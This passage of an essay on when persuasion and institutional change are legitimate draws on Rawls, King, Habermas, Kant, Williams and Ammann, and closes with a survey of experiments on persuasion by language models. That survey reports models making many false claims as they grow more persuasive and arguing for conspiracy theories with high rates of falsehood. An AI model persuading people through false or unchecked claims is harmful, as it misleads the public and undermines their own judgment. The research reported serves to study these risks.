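Language models can hold such conversations too. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,108 American adults and found a reduction in prejudice of about 2.6 points out of 100 five weeks later. Attitudes changed most when the model told a concrete story about an immigrant, while purely informational exchanges did not predict any change. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026)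 tested a simpler chatbot with pre-written messages on anti-transgender prejudice. The results were positive but less certain because many people dropped out. When a canvasser describes a friend, the listener gets evidence about a real person, but a story about a friend the model made up would stir the same feeling without providing that evidence.

### Rawls and King on breaking the law

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as public, non-violent and conscientious law-breaking, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice by asking it to check the law against principles it already holds, and they show that they are serious by accepting arrest. Rawls thought that such an act may warn and admonish but is not itself a threat, so on his view it is an unusual way of making an argument.

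Martin Luther King defended the use of pressure in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963). Police had arrested him for marching in defiance of a court order while Black residents were boycotting the downtown shops. Shop owners had earlier promised to take down their humiliating racial signs, but most of the signs had stayed up. King explained that the organisers had timed the campaign for the Easter shopping season. He wrote that direct action aims to "create such a crisis and foster such a tension" that a community which has refused to negotiate must face the issue.

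Both descriptions fit Birmingham, but they apply to different people. Rawls's account applies to the Americans who watched on television and had to ask themselves whether segregation was just. King's applies to the shop owners, who agreed in May to desegregate their lunch counters and fitting rooms. An owner who did this to save his business complied, perhaps without thinking any better of integration.

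The boycott is a problem for anyone who thinks that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation. They could call it manipulative but justified, which seems an odd description of something so open. They could call it coercion, at least for an owner who faced ruin, though customers do not owe anyone their business. Most plausibly, they could narrow the account, as Rudinow did, to pressure that plays on a weakness. An owner who gives in because he is losing money is responding sensibly to a real cost, so defenders of the pressure account have to concede that some pressure is not manipulative.

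The purpose of the pressure also matters. The boycott forced the owners to negotiate, but they could still argue about the terms. The assembly's supporters, by contrast, keep ringing their neighbour's bell until she signs a statement of support, whatever she thinks of the assembly.

### Boycotts and shaming that silence people

Economic pressure can also serve the other side. In 1955, 53 Black residents of Yazoo City, Mississippi, signed a petition to desegregate the schools. The local Citizens' Council, a white segregationist group, published their names in the newspaper. Employers fired signers, shopkeepers refused to serve them, and nearly all the signers withdrew their names.

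The cause was unjust, and the pressure also differed from Birmingham's in what it punished. The shop owners suffered for how they treated customers, and could have changed that without pretending to believe anything, whereas the petitioners suffered for saying what they wanted. Punishing people for stating their views produces what Kuran calls preference falsification. A neighbour who saw the names disappear might have concluded that hardly anyone wanted integrated schools.

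Public shaming can inform the public or mislead it. A newspaper that names judges who took bribes shames them for something they did, and gives the public a fact it needs. A campaign that shames people for doubting the assembly makes doubters keep quiet. Their silence makes the assembly look more popular than it is, even if nobody has lied.

Shaming may also be poor persuasion. Kalla and Broockman suggest that condemnation can discourage prejudiced behaviour while making prejudiced people more determined to defend their views. They mention Hillary Clinton's 2016 description of many of Donald Trump's supporters as a "basket of deplorables", which his campaign soon repeated in its own advertisements.

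### When the law changes before opinion does

A court can change an institution without waiting for the public to agree. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled, in Obergefell v. Hodges, that same-sex couples had a right to marry. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times, before and after the ruling. Afterwards, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions had not changed.

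The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes an earlier experiment in which Tankard and Paluck gave people a made-up expert opinion that a favourable ruling was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who read that it was likely became more supportive of gay marriage and expected more support from others. The prospect of a ruling could therefore change opinions in a controlled setting, though the real ruling did not change them within a few weeks. Opinions may still change later. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed their own marriage laws.

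People don't always infer from a high court's ruling that the public agrees with it. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* that perceived public support for legal abortion then rose by 2.4 percentage points in their panel. They think this was because the media extensively covered opposition to the ruling. Between the spring survey, taken before a draft of the ruling leaked, and the final decision, the Court's perceived legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose among Republicans.

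Changing perceived norms did not by itself make the marriage ruling manipulative. The judges acted in public, under powers that Americans already accepted, and gave written reasons that anyone could challenge. Polls already showed that most Americans favoured same-sex marriage, so people who took the ruling as a sign of majority support were right. If most Americans had been opposed, that inference would have been wrong, but the judges would not have lied about public opinion by deciding a case.

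### Lessig on what an act means

*The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, examines how governments can change what people infer about someone from his actions. One of its examples is duelling. A gentleman who refused a challenge looked like a coward, and a law that merely punished duellists did not help him, because obeying it also looked like fear. A law that barred duellists from public office let him refuse honourably, on the ground that he had to remain free to serve his country.

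The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did something similar for white restaurant owners in the South. Before the Act, an owner who served Black customers seemed to be taking a side, or to care more about money than about his white neighbours' feelings. Afterwards he might simply have been obeying the law. Lessig suggests that some owners welcomed the Act for this reason.

These laws were defensible partly because they changed the meaning by changing the facts. The gentleman really could lose his right to hold office, and the restaurant owner really had to serve everyone. A health ministry that secretly paid screenwriters to give cigarettes only to unpleasant characters would also change what smoking meant, but viewers would be learning from a pattern the ministry had planted. Lessig saw that people tend to resist when they notice a government trying to change meanings, which gives governments a motive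 to hide what they are doing.

### Who decides what "marriage" means?

Words can also lead people to a conclusion before they have considered it. Stevenson, the emotivist whom MacIntyre criticised, described the method in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. If a critic says that "true culture" is imaginative sensitivity, listeners who admire cultured people may start admiring imaginative ones. Stevenson noticed that "real" and "true" often signal such a definition.

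Both sides used persuasive definitions in the dispute over marriage. Opponents of reform said that marriage is by definition the union of a man and a woman, so two men cannot marry. Supporters said that real marriage is a loving commitment, so many same-sex couples were married already. Each side built its conclusion into its definition, so neither argument gives a reason for or against giving same-sex couples the legal rights of spouses.

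Philosophers have recently written a lot about conceptual engineering, which means changing concepts on purpose. Sally Haslanger asks what we want a concept to do for us and whether a revised one would do it better. The case for same-sex marriage can be made openly in this way. Suppose the law recognises marriages so that partners can inherit from each other, make medical decisions for each other and raise children together. Same-sex couples need these things too, so the law should count them as married. In Searle's terms, the proposal changes which couples can be the X and leaves the status Y mostly unchanged. An opponent can see which claims to dispute, such as the claim that these are the purposes of marriage.

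David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) suggests testing an argument over a word by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. In a debate about marriage, neither side could then rely on a persuasive definition of "marriage", but they could still disagree about inheritance and children.

The test has a limit with institutions, because people may want the word itself. By 2008, California gave registered domestic partners nearly all the rights of spouses. Same-sex couples still went to court for the word "marriage", and they won because a separate name suggested their relationships had lower standing. The campaigners could not drop the word from their demands, but they could explain why they wanted it.

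Even if no definition is neutral, that does not by itself justify a campaigner in quietly choosing the one that helps their cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who is riding in a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

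The assembly's campaigners would face this temptation with the word "democracy". If they only call the assembly "true democracy", a voter who values democracy may support the assembly without asking whether a lottery gives her what she values. They could instead point out that ancient Athenians filled most of their public offices by lot, and admit that she would lose the power to vote the members out. She could then decide whether to accept the new meaning. Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber argued in 2022 that it should be hard to change a whole society's concepts, because in a liberal democracy nobody should have the power to make everyone else adopt a new concept.

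### What the defensible cases share

The defensible cases have several features in common:

- What people came to feel or believe fitted the facts, including facts about how common or how likely something was.
- The advocates did not hide who they were or what they wanted.
- Any pressure fell on what people did, and left them free to say what they thought.
- People could argue back and had some way to reverse the change later.

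Birmingham is a hard case for this list. In May 1963, when too few adults were willing to go to jail, the organisers sent schoolchildren to march. The police arrested hundreds of them on the first day. On the second, police commissioner Bull Connor turned fire hoses and dogs on the marchers, and the photographs shocked people around the world. The organisers had expected something like this. In Albany, Georgia, the year before, a shrewder police chief had arrested protesters quietly, and that campaign had achieved little.

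The photographs may therefore have misled viewers about how southern police usually behaved, much as the Horton ad misled viewers about prisoners on leave. The most famous one shows a dog lunging at Walter Gadsden, a teenage bystander. But the police did use dogs on unarmed young people, and Albany was as segregated as Birmingham. Viewers who had thought of segregation as a peaceful local custom got a more accurate idea of how it was maintained. King had also written openly about wanting a crisis, and Congress still had to debate and pass a civil rights law.

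The campaign seems to pass, though not easily. The list does not settle whether the organisers should have put children in front of the hoses. Malcolm X and Attorney General Robert Kennedy criticised them for it. If the critics were right, the organisers wronged the children, even if they did not manipulate anyone who saw the pictures.

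## When is a public's new acceptance its own?

Even if campaigners are open, accurate and fair, people may come to accept an institution without judging it for themselves. Many never hear the arguments. They learn about the institution at school, get used to it, or follow officials who already treat it as binding. Rules for campaigners would not cover most of this, so several philosophers have proposed tests for the whole process by which people come to accept something.

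### Habermas on agreement and success

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished two ways of getting others to cooperate. In strategic action, a speaker uses whatever means will bring about the result she wants. In communicative action, she seeks agreement that her goal is reasonable, by making claims that her listeners can challenge. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains the difference through people's reasons for cooperating. If a minister threatens to cut a town's road grant unless its council follows the citizens' assembly's rulings, the council may obey, but only to keep the grant. If she convinces the councillors that residents chosen by lot will judge fairly, they follow the rulings for the same reason she supports them.

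Habermas thought that anyone who speaks in order to reach agreement implicitly claims that her statement is true, that it is right or appropriate, and that she is sincere. A listener can reject any of these claims, and the speaker must then give him reasons. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists some rules for the argument that follows. Anyone able to speak may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones, and express their desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Under these rules, people should yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". A public's acceptance would then be its own if it rested on claims that people were free to challenge and the campaigners could have defended.

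This explains what the paid professor did wrong without any theory of how his viewers' minds work. They thought he was giving his honest opinion, when he was trying to produce a result. Alan Gross, a scholar of rhetoric, quotes Habermas's distinction between this kind of manipulation and "systematically distorted communication", in which a speaker deceives himself about what he is doing. The makers of the assembly's film may have deceived themselves in this way. They believed they were informing viewers, but they chose the version that won the most support.

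A campaigner can want to win and still engage in communicative action, as Habermas later defined it, if she wins only by getting people to understand and accept her claims. So the fact that campaigners want to win does not show that politics is full of strategic action. Habermas also allowed openly strategic dealings in areas such as markets, where everyone knows that the others are pursuing their own success and the law sets limits. Two councils, for example, could bargain over how many houses each would build without deceiving each other.

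The British philosopher Bernard Williams observed that good arguments and good teachers have power over people. Habermas wanted to exclude only illegitimate power, but Williams doubted that anyone could say in general, before a conversation starts, which power is illegitimate. Habermas's rules give a partial answer, because one can check whether opponents were allowed to speak, but they don't settle how much charm, repetition or advertising money is too much. They seem more useful for finding particular faults in a debate than for certifying that a whole country has made up its own mind.

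### Could the campaign announce its method?

In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a simpler test. An action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity, meaning that announcing the principle would defeat its purpose or make everyone oppose it. Kant's examples include a state that promises aid to an ally but intends to break the promise whenever its own survival is at stake. If the state announced this intention, nobody would ally with it. Rawls similarly required people to choose principles of justice on the assumption that everyone will know them.

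A campaign can apply the test to itself before it acts. A professor paid to say he is independent would be no use to the campaign if it disclosed the payment, and a faked crowd would stop impressing people if its organisers announced that they had hired it. Other kinds of hidden influence also fail the test, and no one has to decide whether they bypass reason.

Kant saw that passing the test proves little, because someone with far superior power has no need to hide his plans. He concluded that rebellion is always wrong, even against a tyrant, because rebels have to keep their intentions secret. But a ruler with irresistible power can openly announce that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt. The ministry's dissidents therefore fail the test for faking a demonstration, while the police who would arrest them pass. Among ordinary people too, some objectionable methods, such as the guilt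 trip Janice's father used, work in the open.

The test becomes more plausible if people have to announce their general policy rather than each act. A police force can tell the public that it sometimes uses undercover officers without naming them. The dissidents could likewise defend the rule that people who risk arrest for speaking may fake a demonstration. The professor still fails the test, because viewers who knew that the campaign sometimes paid people to pose as independent would stop trusting its experts.

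Kant added that a maxim that *needs* publicity to succeed is in harmony with people's rights. The conditional pledge is an example, since residents can't sign a pledge they have never heard of. But a blackmailer's threat also has to reach its victim, so needing publicity can't be enough either.

### Lukes and Williams on support that power creates

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes described three ways of exercising power, which help explain why powerful people may have so little to hide. One is to win open disputes, and another is to keep an issue off the agenda. Lukes discussed Gary, Indiana, a badly polluted town that US Steel had built. Neighbouring East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962, apparently because people expected US Steel to object, although the company said very little. The third way, which Lukes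 suggested might be the supreme exercise of power, is to shape what people want so that they never have a grievance.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether contented people have had their desires shaped in this way. Lukes thought they might have real interests they did not recognise, but a critic who claims to know other people's real interests can easily be wrong or condescending. Williams's solution is to examine where their acceptance came from.

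*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) starts from the idea that a state must offer some justification to each person over whom it claims authority. Its success in controlling people cannot be that justification, because might does not make right. Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification does not support it if that acceptance was "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". Suppose a regime runs every school and newspaper and then cites its 95 per cent approval rating. As Newey says in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, people's willingness to accept a regime may be an artefact of power, in which case the rating shows only that the schools and newspapers are effective.

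Williams admitted that it is difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Democracies also make children go to school, where they learn to value democracy. In an earlier book, he had suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. He imagined a disadvantaged group reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. We believe that our society is just.
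2. We believe it only because members of the ruling group taught us to.
3. They have the authority to teach us this only if the society is in fact just.
4. They would probably believe and teach it even if it were false, because it keeps them in power.

Anyone who reaches the fourth step has lost her reason for believing the first. Mathematics lessons are different, even though they are compulsory, because teachers have no obvious motive to teach false arithmetic and pupils learn to check the answers. Lessons about democracy fall in between. They are easier to defend if pupils also read democracy's critics and can compare their country with others.

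Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle condemns too much. He reads it as a test for circular belief, in which people trust the rulers on the rulers' own authority, and he thinks Williams was wrong to treat every failure of the test as a subtle form of coercion. Aytac's objection concerns people who accept a government because of an identity that its treatment of others has given them. For example, a government's brutality towards foreigners might make its citizens proud to belong to a strong nation, and they might accept its rule for that reason alone. Its coercive power would have produced their acceptance, but it would have coerced only the foreigners. Aytac would apply the principle only to domination.

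He seems right that these citizens are not dominated. But their pride is still a poor reason to think the government has a right to rule them, and the wider principle is the better test of whether their acceptance counts as support.

### Ammann on directing one's own change of values

Williams's principle is about power and its justification, but people's values can also change without a ruler's involvement. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that values are malleable and do not simply unfold from a fixed plan. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. Ammann draws on L. A. Paul's account of transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change what people care about in ways they cannot foresee. Ammann also uses Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone pursues a thing before she can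 fully appreciate it, because she has an inkling that it is worthwhile.

In the next essay of the series, Ammann asks when such a change is legitimate, and compares three people who all end up loving jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, until he loves the music as much as the friend who first took him.
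- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz too.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that chooses what a website shows each user, supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

Daniel, Elsa and Finley all come to love jazz, so loving jazz cannot be what is wrong with Elsa's case. Ammann proposes that a change of values is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it. Daniel chose to keep listening and could have stopped at any point. The cult took most of this control away from Elsa. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced them to watch the videos, but they did not set out to learn about jazz, and the company may have designed the system to keep people watching.

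A change can fail the test even if its results are good. Ammann accepts that the test would forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone oppose war, unless people had some way to back out. A commenter on the essay objected that some worthwhile changes cannot be interrupted safely, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Perhaps one's wiser future self would approve of crossing. Ammann replies that we do not know what that self would say, or even whether there is only one, and that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. The test could also allow a change people can't undo if they agree to it in advance, as most parents do before having a child.

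Influence that removes the wish to stop is harder to deal with. Once Elsa had become devoted to the cult, it could leave its doors unlocked and she would technically be free to leave. She would therefore need control throughout the process, especially at the beginning, while she still has doubts. She would also need to hear from people outside the cult and take breaks long enough for the drugs and the pressure to wear off. Ammann calls the proposal a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education. It faces a problem there because small children direct very little of their own upbringing, though good parents hand over more control as the children grow.

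### When legitimate change is blocked

Ammann's second risk is that people may be unable to change their values when they have good reason to. A government that banned concerts would have wronged Daniel even though it left his tastes unchanged. The obstruction can also be accidental. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure crowds out the richer value it was meant to represent. A school that judges itself by average grades may stop noticing whether its pupils are curious. Similarly, a manager who reads job applications may discover a quality she had never thought to look for, but a program that scores them by last year's criteria will continue to leave that quality out of its scores.

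Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related danger at Google DeepMind. Each person in the model has an AI assistant that keeps a record of her values and pulls her back towards it. Let V be her present values, M the assistant's record, and E the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people and random exploration, the rules are

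M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)).

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, α is how strongly it pulls her, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. If conditions change at a steady rate, these rules imply that her values will settle into a lag of

(1/w)(1 + α/λ)

steps behind them. With w = 0.5 and no assistant, the lag is two steps. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 increases it to six, while one that updates four times as fast increases it only to three. She may not notice the problem, because in the model people go on using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date.

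The result depends on assistants pulling people towards their past values, which some may not do. The model also defines good adaptation as having values that suit current conditions, so an abolitionist in a slave-owning society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary. Still, the model illustrates why leaving people's values undisturbed is not always neutral. A city could keep the assembly unpopular, without arguing against it, by giving every resident an assistant that pulls them towards their past values.

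### "They are glad now"

People who have changed others' minds by doubtful means often point out in their defence that the people they influenced are glad of the change. This defence has some appeal because it lets people judge their own lives. Adults are often grateful for lessons they resented as children, and it would be odd to ignore their gratitude.

But Elsa is glad too. She judges what the cult did by the love of jazz it gave her. Any influence that is thorough enough will pass this test, including the kinds the test is most needed to detect.

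Some invented figures show how weak gladness can be as evidence that a change was good for someone. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the change served her well by the standards she had beforehand. If she still has those standards, she might be 90 per cent likely to be glad when it served her well and 30 per cent likely when it didn't. Learning that she is glad then raises the chance that it served her well from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the influence that produced the change also taught her to like the result, those likelihoods might be 99 and 90 per cent. In that case, learning that she is glad raises the chance only to about 52 per cent, while learning that she regrets the change lowers it to about 9 per cent. Regret is therefore much better evidence than gladness when the influence has pushed people towards being glad.

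Asking her earlier self instead doesn't solve the problem. Before the concerts, Daniel could not appreciate what he would come to love, and many white Southerners who later accepted desegregation would have rejected it beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues mention a compromise by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks that a person whose values change should give weight to her past, present and expected future selves. This may help someone making her own decision, but it is less suitable for judging a persuader, who could change a person's values so that she is later grateful and then use her gratitude to justify the persuasion.

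Daniel's standards also changed, so a change of standards does not show that anything went wrong. But it does mean that we cannot judge from his gladness whether anything did, and have to look at how he came to be glad. Endorsement would be better evidence if people gave it after learning how someone had influenced them, as Williams suggested, or under what the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think.

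### Two campaigns with the same result

Suppose the assembly could come about in either of two ways. In the first, the debate, campaigners argue for it at public meetings for a year. Opponents get equal time, anyone can ask questions, and the campaigners publish their methods and the full cost of the earlier trial. Residents then approve the assembly in a referendum. The proposal includes a clause, which everyone has discussed, that prevents anyone from abolishing the assembly for 30 years.

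In the second, the trial run, the government opens the assembly without debate. It announces that it is relying on people's tendency to get used to new institutions. It makes the councils obey the assembly's rulings and requires every resident to take a two-day course, written by the assembly, on why lotteries are fair. Critics can publish what they like, and residents vote every year on whether to abolish the assembly.

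Five years later, 70 per cent of residents accept the assembly in either case, and most of them say they are glad to have it.

| Test | The debate | The trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas: claims that people could challenge | Passes | Fails |
| Kant and Rawls: a method that works when announced | Passes | Passes |
| Williams: acceptance that the power itself did not produce | Passes | Probably fails |
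| Ammann: control over the change | Passes at first, then partly fails | Mixed |
| Later endorsement | Passes | Passes |

The tests of publicity and later endorsement give the same result for both campaigns. The government could be frank about the trial run because it had the power to go ahead anyway, a weakness in the publicity test that Kant noticed. Habermas's test distinguishes the campaigns, because in the trial run habit and a compulsory course changed residents' minds, and nobody had to answer their objections first.

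The result of Williams's test depends on how much the course contributed to residents' acceptance of the assembly. Suppose the government had excused a random tenth of residents from the course. If 68 per cent of this group accepted the assembly, the course made little difference, but if only 25 per cent did, it probably produced most of the acceptance. The comparison would be imperfect, because the excused residents would still talk to people who had taken the course. Even the first result would leave some doubt about whether the assembly passes, since residents may have got used to it only because the government forced the councils to obey.

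Only Ammann's test shows a fault in the debate. Residents directed the change at the start, and each can still change her mind. But Ammann wrote about individuals, and a public also needs a way to act when it changes its mind. By the twentieth year, many residents will never have voted on the assembly, and they may accept it mainly because they can't get rid of it. In the trial run, residents had no say at the beginning and could not refuse the course, but they can reverse the result every year.

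The 70 per cent therefore has a better claim to be the public's own decision in the debate than in the trial run, at least in the fifth year. That claim will weaken as the 30 years go on. The trial run's claim could grow stronger if residents learned how the course had influenced them, heard the other side and still voted to keep the assembly. The campaigners could fix the debate just by dropping the 30-year clause. To fix the trial run, the government would have to make the course voluntary, let someone other than the assembly write it, and hold the debate it skipped.

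## What have experiments found about persuasion by AI?

In the past few years, researchers have run many experiments on whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds. In most of them, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a written conversation with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare these answers with those of a control group, who usually talk about something else.

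The results are averages, so an effect of 10 percentage points (pp) could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50. They also don't show by themselves whether the models gave people reasons or influenced them in some other way. Finding that out requires looking at what the models wrote and how people responded.

### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

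Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, people in the UK discussed one of ten policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

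| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, more than the estimated effect of any individual human persuader. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

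The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive. A friendlier manner doesn't explain the result as well, because the restriction lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

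The AI did offer many considerations, but it is less clear that people weighed them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and their data cannot separate them. Suppose an AI gives a resident 37 claims in favour of the citizens' assembly. Each claim might move her a little. Or most might have no effect on her, but one about rents in her own street might persuade her. In both cases she is responding to reasons. The third possibility is that she stops following the details and concludes that a case with so many claims behind it must be strong, in which case she is responding more to the number of claims than to their content.

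The effects shrank greatly over time. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the policies once more. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed people, one might expect its effect to fade faster than the humans'. It did not, but this is weak evidence because so little of either effect remained.

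In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to an AI and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

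The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is a way of giving reasons. But participants also rated it well above the canvassers for getting them to plan their donation and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, an old sales technique that is not obviously a reason to donate. They rated the AI higher on everything else too, so these ratings may only reflect a general feeling that it had convinced them.

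### Facts, personal details and training

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a model persuasive. They ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues, and gave the models eight different sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Models told to use deep canvassing, or to appeal to the listener's moral values, persuaded people less than those given the plain instruction.

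This seems to conflict with the AI deep canvassing experiment on undocumented immigrants, where stories did better than information, but the two experiments measured different things. People may want facts when they judge a policy, while a story may do more to change how they feel about a group of people. Even so, the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments did no better with stories, shared values or careful listening than with facts, though they were all discussing policies.

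In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to each person added only 0.43 points on average, even when the researchers gave the model a participant's age, party and own explanation of their views. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring a message, or from holding a conversation instead of sending one generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, however, found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The evidence that tailoring adds little therefore looks firmer than the evidence that conversation helps. Many people have worried that AI will work out each person's weaknesses and tailor its arguments to them, and these results don't rule that out for a system that has interacted with someone for years.

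How developers trained a model mattered more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the main stage of training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after that stage, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points for two freely available models and made the smaller one, which had seemed much weaker, about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

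A system that works this way may send good arguments, but it chooses them for their predicted effect. The makers of the assembly's film chose their version in much the same way, but a model can choose separately for each reply to each person.

Other experiments used real elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes studies in which chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to ten points, and about one person in ten changed their voting intention. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which models were also more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.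 Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Did it matter whether the claims were true?

In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, though one would hope that true claims would be more persuasive if people were weighing the facts they received. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and compared their answers with an automated fact-check. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

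This is perhaps not surprising. If a conversation with the AI lasted 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, the AI made a new one about every 23 seconds. A resident who reads that a trial assembly cut housing waiting lists by a fifth could in principle check that claim and reject it, but she can't do the same for every claim at that pace.

Accuracy was reasonably good overall in the 2025 experiments, where 81 per cent of the models' claims were more accurate than not. It tended to fall when the models became more persuasive:

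- The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made about 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the other version.
- When the researchers told that version to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.
- Choosing replies by their predicted effect lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the freely available models.

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims than when they told it to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. This suggests that the models did not persuade people by deceiving them, and that the falsehoods were a by-product of making so many claims. Someone who wants to persuade the public would therefore gain little by having a model lie, but would also lose little by being careless about the truth.

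### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The policy experiments mostly concern questions on which reasonable people disagree, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used claims that were nearly all false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the theory that the US government was behind the 11 September 2001 attacks. A model then argued for or against the theory.

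| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

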